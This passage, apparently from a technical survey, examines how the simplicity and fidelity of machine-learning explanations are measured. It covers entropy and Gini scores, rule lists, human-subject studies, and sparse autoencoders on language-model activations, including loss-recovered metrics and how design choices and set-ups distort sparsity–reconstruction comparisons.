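Entropy, H, is the average surprise of drawing one feature at random, with each feature's share of the credit as its probability. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. H is 0 when one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal credit.

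For the attributions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the large share contributes 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.03 and each small one contributes 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.046, so the entropy H is about 0.17 nats. For (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), H is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The first explanation uses twice as many features but has about a quarter of the entropy.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use another measure of concentration, the Gini index, to score explanations of image classifiers. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one share has everything, so a higher value means a simpler explanation. Adding a third set of attributions gives three measures and three different orders:

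| Attributions | Nonzero features | Entropy (nats) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) | 4 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The second row is the simplest by count, but the first row is the simplest by both entropy and the Gini index. The third row is the most complex by entropy, and the second is the most complex by the Gini index.

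Each measure can mislead. Entropy ignores signs, so (0.5, −0.5) scores the same as (0.5, 0.5), although a reader has to follow one fact for approval and one against it. Many tiny attributions can also raise entropy substantially. An explanation with one feature at a share of 0.5 and 500 features at 0.001 has an entropy of about 3.8 nats, the same as 45 equal features. The Gini index depends on how many irrelevant features the analyst includes. If the second row had 38 zeros instead of two, its Gini index would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, while its count and entropy would not change.

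Averaging explanations can also increase their entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two methods that assign two features the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features. A team that averages several methods to reduce noise may therefore get a more complex explanation. Bhatt and colleagues designed two ways to combine methods without this increase.

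Much of the disagreement goes away if the analyst cuts each list to its k largest attributions and measures fidelity for every k. Keeping only the largest attribution discards 3% of the credit in the first row of the table and 21% in the third. Whether that loss matters depends on the model, and a fidelity–simplicity curve would show it.

### Counts depend on the vocabulary

All of these measures assume an agreed list of what counts as one part. Parity shows how much they depend on that list. Suppose a network reads ten yes-or-no facts and refuses whenever an odd number of them are true. An analyst wants to describe it exactly with rules made of ANDs, with "approve" as the default.

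If a rule leaves out one of the ten facts, then for every applicant it covers, it also covers another who differs only in that fact, and the network gives those two people opposite answers. A rule that is always right must therefore test all ten facts, so it covers exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations. Half of the combinations have an odd number of true facts, so the analyst needs 512 rules with ten tests each. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves. Every sufficient reason contains all ten facts, and an attribution that splits the credit equally among them has the maximum entropy, ln 10. If the vocabulary includes the word "parity", the explanation needs only one line.

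An analyst would not see the problem from a fidelity–simplicity curve. If all combinations are equally common, "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 0.5 and each correct rule adds about 0.001. With 256 rules, fidelity is 0.75. The curve is a long straight slope, so the analyst would naturally conclude that the network has no simple explanation.

An analyst can also make the count misleadingly low by defining a word to mean "whatever the network answers", which gives every network a one-word explanation with perfect fidelity. A count is meaningful only when the vocabulary is fixed beforehand and the reader knows the words. Description lengths have the same problem because they depend on the choice of coding language.

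Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar. To test how the alphabet affects LIME, they used a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of the medieval Avila Bible from ten measurements of the writing. They had LIME explain one of the tree's wrong answers with three versions of the features, and each explanation listed ten features. With the original measurements, LIME ranked the features that the tree used for that answer highest and got the directions of their effects right. When they replaced three random measurements with a meaningless value, LIME got some directions wrong, yet its R² rose from 0.13 to 0.39. When they replaced exact values with ranges, R² fell to 0.09, but the explanation matched the tree's rules better than the one with meaningless values. This is a single passage, but it shows that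 one can't safely compare either fidelity scores or counts of features across alphabets.

### A short formula that is faithful to the wrong thing

A small count and a high fidelity can go together with a false picture of the world. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, study symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits some data. They measure a formula's size by its nodes, meaning its variables, constants and operations. One of their test problems, known as Friedman #2, generates its data from

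y = √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²)

The program returned x₁ · x₂ every time. This formula has three nodes and an R² of 0.997, and it leaves out x₀ and x₃. With x₀ = 100, x₁ = 1,000, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 5, the true value is about 510 and the formula gives 500. If x₁ is 200 and x₂ is 0.1 instead, the true value is about 102 and the formula gives 20. An R² of 0.997 is possible only if cases like the second carry little weight in the data.

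Mayrhuber and colleagues then had a language model describe each fitted formula in words. A second language model had to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. A description passed if the reconstructed formula closely matched the fitted one on 200 random inputs. All 50 runs for Friedman #2 passed. These very short formulas therefore got the highest fidelity the test can record, but a specialist who read the description would still conclude that x₀ doesn't matter. Mayrhuber and colleagues call the preference for short formulas double-edged here. On another problem, 90% of the descriptions passed even though the fitted formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30 against the data.

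Mayrhuber and colleagues also checked whether larger formulas need more detailed descriptions. The language model could write at five levels of detail, and the loop raised the level until a description passed. The number of nodes correlated only weakly with the level needed (r = 0.28, for formulas of 3 to 17 nodes). On four of the five problems, results varied more across repeated attempts at the same formula than across different formulas. The test involved no human readers, and they list a study with people as future work. Bassan and colleagues also take it as well established that smaller sufficient reasons are easier to interpret. Experiments on people partly support this.

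### What people prefer

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, citing studies by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, write that people generally regard simple and broadly applicable explanations as good ones. They add that this research assumes the explanations are true. A surrogate is usually wrong for some inputs, so a preference for simplicity may mislead people when they judge surrogates, even if it helps them choose among true explanations.

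The preference for fewer causes can mislead even when every candidate explanation might be true. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A rare disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 would cause both. Two common, unrelated diseases, which each affect 1 person in 20, would cause one symptom each. The chance of having both common diseases is 1 in 400, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely.

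Rule-learning programs have a similar bias. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, argues that they tend to produce short rules because they favour conditions that exclude many negative examples. He disputes the usual statistical defence of short rules, because a longer rule often covers as many examples. Suppose "missed a payment" and "missed a payment, has no savings and rents" pick out the same 80 applicants. Both rules fit the data equally well, but the second tells an officer more about those applicants.

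### Which kinds of length slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured people's effort directly. They wrote decision sets by hand that described what food an alien likes or what medicine suits its symptoms. They chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Each participant saw a decision set with one case and had to do one of three things: work out the recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

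They recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for each of six experiments. After removing those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over a question, they kept between 52 and 70 per experiment, or 367 of 900. They varied one kind of complexity in each experiment and estimated how many seconds each extra unit added to a correct answer:

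| What they varied | Range | Seconds per unit (medicine / food) | Seconds over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the set | 2 to 10 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 9 / 8 |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2 to 5 | 2.4 / 1.6 | 7 / 5 |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 24 / 24 |
| Repeated terms | 2 to 5 | 1.9 / 0.9 | 6 / 3 |

New concepts slowed people the most, while the effect of repeated terms was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of length was in between. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only in the food experiment, but the table of p-values shows stronger evidence in the medicine experiment.

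Lage and colleagues also tested "concepts", which were combinations of facts that could recur in the rule set. They either wrote each concept out in full in every rule that used it or defined it once under a new name. They expected names to help by shortening the lines, but participants were slower with names, by about 13 seconds for medicine and 8 for food. Participants met each name for the first time in the question, so the result doesn't show how a familiar word like "parity" would affect speed. Lage and colleagues suggest testing familiar concepts and ones that recur more often. They also cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts can sometimes speed people up if they recognise the concepts. An analyst who adds a word to the vocabulary should probably count it towards the explanation's complexity if the reader has to learn it, and give it little weight if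 the reader already knows it.

Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers have put too much weight on keeping rules from overlapping and should attend more to length and new concepts. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because it varied how often the facts of a case recur in the rules, whereas overlap in Lakkaraju and colleagues' sense occurs when one case satisfies several rules. Overlap is harmful when those rules give conflicting answers, but participants working out a recommendation got credit for any combination of correct categories, so they did not need to resolve conflicts. Having to do so might slow readers far more than repetition does.

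### Whether people can predict what the model will do

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, no kind of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence that complexity has no effect. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder material would mainly have slowed them down, and the practice questions had already removed most of the people who struggled with the format. The kind of question did affect accuracy, which was significantly lower when people had to judge the effect of a changed fact than when they only had to work out the recommendation.

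Lakkaraju and colleagues found large differences in students' accuracy when they compared their decision set with the Bayesian list. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and showed each student one of the two models, both learned from the medical records. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a disease. They also answered two questions by describing all the patients to whom the model would assign a particular disease.

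| | Decision set | Bayesian list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

The number of rules (12 against 11) would have predicted almost no difference, and the number of tests would probably have favoured the list. Lakkaraju and colleagues' cumulative length, which counts the earlier rules as part of each rule in a list, did predict the direction of the difference. The mistakes fit this explanation, since students who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones have failed. But the questions favoured sets, because describing everyone with a disease from a list means combining several rules with all their exceptions. An officer deciding one application can go down a list and stop at the first match. The study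 didn't test that task, and it compared only one model of each kind on one dataset.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw functionally identical models that predicted house prices. The models differed only in how many features people saw and whether people could see the model's workings or just its output. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, which supports using feature counts to measure simplicity for this purpose.

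Bassan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who saw sufficient reasons predicted a model's answers better than people who saw attributions that add up across features.

However, Lage and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found larger models easier to interpret in some cases. They also describe a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied how truthful and how complete a recommendation system's explanations were, and found that completeness mattered for whether people formed an accurate picture of the system. An explanation that leaves out most of what a system does may be quick to read but give people wrong expectations about the rest. Lage and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results may come from different tasks, models or notions of interpretability.

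### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Predicting a model's answer and noticing that the answer is wrong are different skills. An officer who has memorised the bank's three rules can quickly predict that the network will refuse someone who missed a payment. To see that a refusal is a mistake, the officer has to look at the applicant's case and notice, for example, that the missed payment was the bank's own error.

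Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. Showing people the model's workings also made them worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. In the version published in 2021, they tentatively attribute this to information overload. If they are right, a smaller explanation might do less damage, but people's improved ability to predict the model is not evidence that it would.

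Explanations can also make people less critical. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily accept a prediction that comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

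Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. The bank's three rules are a surrogate for the network and disagree with it on 100 of 1,000 applications. If the rules give an officer an absurd answer for an applicant, the network may have made the same mistake, or it may have decided sensibly and the application may be one of the 100 mismatches. Showing the network's own answer next to the rules would identify the mismatches. Where both agree, the officer has to judge the case on its facts.

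A bank that wants officers to catch bad decisions should therefore test whether the rules help them do so. It could give two groups of officers the same past applications, including some the network got wrong, show the rules to only one group, and record how often each group overrules the network. The test should also include applications the network got right, because an officer who overrules everything would catch every mistake.

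## Sparse autoencoders: sparsity against reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model's internal activations, whereas rule lists, trees and attributions describe its answers in terms of its inputs. Researchers who design SAEs routinely plot fidelity against size.

Most of this work is on language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it twice. An attention block first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block processes each token separately. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each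 concept would then correspond to a direction, and an SAE learns a large dictionary of directions.

### Encoding, selecting, decoding

An SAE processes the activations x of one token in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each latent. The result is one number per latent, its pre-activation.
2. An activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The simplest one, ReLU, zeroes the negative ones. The numbers that remain are the latent activations f.
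3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.

In symbols, with x̂ for the reconstruction:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In a toy example with two activations per token, x = (3, 4.5), and four latents have directions (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder gives pre-activations of 5.4, 0.2, −0.7 and −3, and the decoder's constant is zero. ReLU keeps the first two. The reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (3.24, 4.52), and its squared error is 0.24² + 0.02², or about 0.058. Without the second latent, the squared error would be 0.09.

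Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on f)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the squared error, and the penalty grows as more latents are active. If it simply counts them, dropping the second latent saves λ and adds 0.032 of squared error, so the one-latent version is better whenever λ is above 0.032. Training involves no labels for the latents. People or language models work out afterwards what a latent stands for, often from the texts on which it is most active.

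### Each point is one trained SAE

Each SAE gives one point on a plot of fidelity against L0. To draw a curve, researchers train several SAEs of the same design and dictionary size with different values of λ. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, at three places in each of three layers, and evaluated each SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

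L0 is an average, so unlike the number of rules in a list, it can take fractional values. A line between two neighbouring points is therefore a reasonable guess at what an intermediate λ would give. But L0 only counts active latents, so an activation of 0.2 counts as much as one of 5.4. L0 also ignores the size of the dictionary.

### Squared error, variance explained, spliced loss

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers often report R², called "variance explained", or 1 − R², called normalised mean squared error (MSE) or "fraction of variance unexplained".

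A small reconstruction error can still hurt the model's predictions a lot if it falls in a direction that later layers rely on. The other common measure checks for this by replacing the activations at one place in the model with the SAE's reconstruction, running the remaining layers as usual, and recording the prediction loss. This loss is the average surprise (negative log-probability) of the token that actually came next, usually in nats. The increase over the original loss is called "delta LM loss". An increase of 0.2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 18%, since e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82.

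Squared error and spliced loss can rank SAEs differently. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compared BatchTopK with another design on Gemma 2 2B at average L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had the lower squared error at all three, but the lower spliced loss only at 16.

### The "loss recovered" score

Many papers convert the spliced loss into a percentage. They measure the model's loss a third time after setting the activations to zero ("zero-ablation") and calculate

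loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) ÷ (zero-ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the spliced loss is 2.2 and the zero-ablated loss is 12. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%, even though splicing raised the model's loss by 10%.

The score is so high because zeroing the whole residual stream makes the model worse than random guessing. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 2.54 for Gemma-7B and 19.59 after zeroing the residual stream at layer 20. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.5 nats. An SAE that reduced Gemma to this kind of random guessing would therefore have a loss recovered of about 47%.

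They acknowledge the problem and think replacing activations with their average would give a better zero point. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, adopts that baseline, fits a curve to each family of SAEs, and summarises the gap between two designs with a few fitted numbers. As with a hypervolume, a reader of those numbers could miss that the curves cross. At a single place in a single model, changing the baseline only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so the ranking of SAEs stays the same. The choice of baseline matters when someone reads the percentage by itself or compares different places.

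Loss recovered can also exceed 100%. At the attention output of layer 27, one of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' SAEs had an L0 that rounded to 0.0 and a loss recovered of 121%. Their text differed from Gemma's training data, and on their text, replacing this block's output with its average lowered the loss. An SAE with almost no active latents also replaces the output with roughly its average, so its score is not evidence that it explained anything.

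### L1 and shrinkage

The early SAEs for language models, such as those of Bricken and colleagues (2023), were trained with a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the latent activations. They did not penalise the number of active latents directly, because tiny changes to the weights almost never change that number, so its gradient is almost always zero.

This penalty also lowers the activations that stay nonzero, an effect called shrinkage. In the toy case, the first latent's direction has length 1, so using that latent alone with activation f gives a squared error of 0.09 + (5.4 − f)². Adding the penalty λf lowers the best value of f from 5.4 to 5.4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best f is 4.9, and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.34. L0 is still 1, so fidelity has fallen with no gain in simplicity.

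The L1 penalty also has a loophole. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Bricken and colleagues closed this loophole by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their activations, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the first. An extra training term makes sure that the deciding part also learns to reconstruct the input. The results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B include these pairs:

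| Place | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.486 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.487 |
| MLP output | L1 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.019 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 0.018 |

In both places, the Gated SAE reaches about the same fidelity as the L1 SAE with fewer than half as many active latents. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents in their dictionaries, to match the extra computation that Gated SAEs need in training. A larger dictionary usually helps, so the comparison may understate the Gated SAE's advantage.

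Some of the L1 SAEs had trained badly, which would exaggerate it. One with an L0 of 124.8 recovered 97.69% of the loss, while another with an L0 of 46.4 recovered 97.95%, so the first was worse on both measures. Only 12% of its latents were ever active in the check for dead latents (those that no longer respond to any input). The L1 SAE in the table's first row doesn't have this problem, as 88% of its latents were alive. The published tables also contain four Gated SAEs with negative L0 values, which must be errors because L0 is an average count. All four were trained with much weaker penalties than the sparse SAEs compared here.

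Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement over the L1 SAE. When the researchers froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and corrected only the sizes of its activations, most of the gap remained. They conclude that the Gated design also learns better directions.

A further experiment kept a trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best few latents, so that one dictionary could produce a whole curve. With only 10 active latents allowed, dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 of around 100 did better than dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 of around 10. A very sparse SAE may therefore have a low point on the standard plot partly because of its dictionary, even though it was trained for that sparsity.

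### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest pre-activations for each token and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy SAE keeps 5.4 at its full value. The researcher also chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. With 32,768 latents, TopK's curve was better than L1's and about the same as Gated's. Its advantage over earlier methods was larger on spliced loss than on squared error.

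Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and finding the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For L1 SAEs, these activations were higher on average than the SAE's own, while for TopK SAEs they showed no such bias. As with Gated SAEs, correcting the activations closed only part of the gap.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged. With ReLU, an SAE can remove a spurious activation of 0.2 by lowering that latent's encoder bias by 0.2, but this also lowers the latent's genuine activations by 0.2. JumpReLU can remove the spurious activation without lowering the genuine ones.

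Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues also penalise L0 directly. If a latent's direction is at right angles to the other active ones, keeping an activation of a reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, the 5.4 is unchanged and the 0.2 becomes zero, whereas the L1 penalty would have reduced the 5.4 to 4.9. The loss on one token jumps as a threshold changes, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, so they can train the thresholds on its slope. They estimate this slope from tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

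On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at equal L0, and as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better. "Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" calls this a "mild improvement". Like TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret.

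BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. Suppose one token has pre-activations of 5.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 3, 2.5 and 2, with all the directions at right angles. TopK with k = 2 keeps two per token, so it drops the 0.1 and the 2, which adds 0.01 + 4 = 4.01 to the squared error. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, so it drops the 0.2 and the 0.1, which adds only 0.05. The average L0 is 2 in both cases. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. BatchTopK did better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small, but the results against JumpReLU were mixed on Gemma.

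Bussmann and colleagues argue for BatchTopK over JumpReLU mainly because it lets one set L0 in advance. They object that earlier comparisons used the JumpReLU SAEs with the L0 closest to a target, which could still be far from the target. This objection applies to the standard JumpReLU penalty, but Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the distance from a chosen L0.

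### Larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also measured how the curve moves as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the normalised squared error with n latents, k of them active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't depend on n. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

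| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With k = 32, a dictionary 128 times as large reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.30. The last row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise that no dictionary captures efficiently. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial when k approaches the number of activations per token.

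Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 128 times as many latents need about 23 times as many tokens. Dead latents were another obstacle. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, but only 7% did in the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

That SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%, almost the same as in the invented example above. Gao and colleagues consider this figure uninformative and instead measure the damage in terms of pretraining, the main training phase on large amounts of text. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computation for pretraining, so one can estimate how much computation would produce a model as weak as the spliced one. Splicing the 16-million-latent SAE into a single layer of GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model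 pretrained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. This measure becomes harsher for larger models if their loss curve flattens, because the same rise in loss then corresponds to a larger cut in computation.

Latents that nobody can interpret can also improve an SAE's spliced loss. In the conference version of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how much fidelity remains when the latents' activations are predicted only from their explanations. A program described each latent of a GPT-2 SAE by short patterns of tokens. The researchers predicted the activations from these patterns, decoded them and spliced the result into the model. The best SAE did better than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but the patterns missed most of what the original reconstruction captured. The patterns can express only very simple rules,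 so better descriptions might recover more.

### Open SAEs in 2025 and 2026

These comparisons of designs date from 2024. BatchTopK is still in use, for example for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and other teams have published SAEs for newer open models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a residual-stream SAE for each covered layer of models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Almost all of these SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a technical paper on a successor, Gemma Scope 2.

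*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, it provides dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with target L0 values of 80 and 160. It plots variance explained and delta LM loss against L0 for each dictionary size. Each curve has only two points and doesn't extend below an L0 of 80, where SAEs are easiest to read.

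*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B. With randomly selected training data, raising the data budget from 5 million to 50 million increased loss recovered from 0.984 to 0.986, and the 500-million baseline reached 0.989, all with an L0 of 86 to 87. Doubling L0 to 170 on the smallest budget gave 0.987. The unrecovered share was almost a third lower for the 500-million baseline than for the smallest budget at the same L0 (1.1% against 1.6%), but the baseline was worse on four of the five other quality scores in the paper's table.

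The same results include a second way of selecting the training data. With 5 million, it gave a loss recovered of 0.968, against 0.984 for random selection. However, the random-selection SAE uses a third more active latents per token (85.6 against 63.4), so neither SAE dominates the other. A fair comparison would need random-selection SAEs with an L0 near 63.

Researchers now often report sparsity-reconstruction curves alongside other tests. *SAEBench* (2025) combines sparsity and reconstruction metrics with seven other evaluations, including tests of how well single latents identify known concepts and whether latents can be used to remove specific knowledge from a model.

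### Why curves from different set-ups don't compare

Two curves are comparable only if the researchers made them with the same dictionary size, model, place in the model and text. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare squared errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary offers more choice for each active latent. By their formula, 16.8 million latents with k = 32 give a lower error than 131,072 latents with k = 128 (0.30 against 0.34), so the larger SAE looks better on both axes. But picking one latent takes 24 yes-or-no answers in the larger dictionary and 17 in the smaller. L0 doesn't count these extra answers, or the work of learning what millions of latents mean. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one latent for every possible activation pattern, which would have perfect fidelity with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

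Differences between places in a model mainly affect loss recovered, through the zero-ablated loss. A rise of 0.486 nats in Gemma-7B gives very different scores depending on where it occurs:

| Place | Zero-ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 98.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 19.59 | 97.2% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 12.45 | 95.1% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 2.69 | −234% |

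Delta LM loss avoids this distortion, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues recommend it for comparing SAEs at different places in a model. But it can make a poor SAE look good at a place that has little effect on the loss. Removing the MLP output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.045, so an SAE there would look bad only if it raised the loss by more than that. Reporting the loss increase from ablation alongside the increase from splicing in the SAE solves both problems.

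An L0 of 128 is a sixth of GPT-2 Small's 768 activations per token, but it would be a smaller fraction in a wider model. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* doubts whether dividing L0 by the width would make very different models comparable. Larger models also seem to need larger dictionaries. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on a series of GPT-4-like models, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same squared error with k = 32.

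The measurements also depend on the text used, including its length. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens of context, Bussmann and colleagues up to 128, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues 1,024 for Gemma-7B. Bussmann and colleagues found that the marker at the start of each text activates very few latents, so including it in the average lowers L0. *Jumping Ahead* leaves such markers out.

The first token can distort variance explained even more. *Qwen-Scope* reports outliers in the activations of some Qwen3 models, especially on the first token of a sequence. Suppose a sequence has 999 ordinary tokens, each with a squared distance of 1 from the average activations, and a first token with a squared distance of 10,000. An SAE that reproduces the first token perfectly but leaves 40% of the variance unexplained on the others has a total squared error of about 400 out of 10,999, so its variance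 explained is 96%. Without the first token, it is 60%.

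## When a better sparsity curve gives worse features

Papers on new SAE designs usually compare sparsity curves and take the design with lower reconstruction error at the same L0, in an otherwise identical set-up, to be the better explanation. This assumes that the directions that rebuild activations best with few latents are also the directions the model uses for its concepts. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its concepts. Researchers can check it in toy models, where they choose the concepts themselves, and they can look for indirect evidence in how well the latents work for other purposes.

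### Too few active latents

Suppose a model represents "cooking" and "quantity" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the concept is present. Half of the tokens that express a quantity come from recipes and so carry both concepts. An SAE may use only one latent per token. With a correct dictionary, it reconstructs quantity tokens outside recipes perfectly, but on recipe tokens it has to drop one of the two concepts, which gives a squared error of 1. The average squared error over all quantity tokens is therefore 0.5.

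If the quantity latent is tilted so that its direction is two parts quantity to one part cooking, the best reconstruction has a squared error of 0.2 on both kinds of token. L0 is 1 either way, so the tilted dictionary dominates the correct one, although its latent no longer stands for either concept. With two latents per token, the advantage disappears. The correct pair makes no errors, while the tilted dictionary still has a squared error of 0.2 on plain quantities, since the SAE would have to subtract some cooking to fix it and latent activations can't be negative.

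Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2026) show that training produces such mixtures. They generated activations from five features at right angles, with an average of two active at a time, which they call the "true L0". One feature tended to appear together with each of the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature they appeared with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly pick up a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

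A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is below its true value, so training does not settle there, wherever it starts. They conclude that the standard plot would lead researchers to reject a method that produced perfect SAEs.

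The ranking is wrong on only part of the plot. At an L0 of 11, training recovered the features exactly, so the correct dictionary was also the best one on the curve. But a curve doesn't show the true L0, and people usually prefer sparser SAEs, which makes them more likely to choose one from the region where the ranking is wrong.

### Looking for the right number

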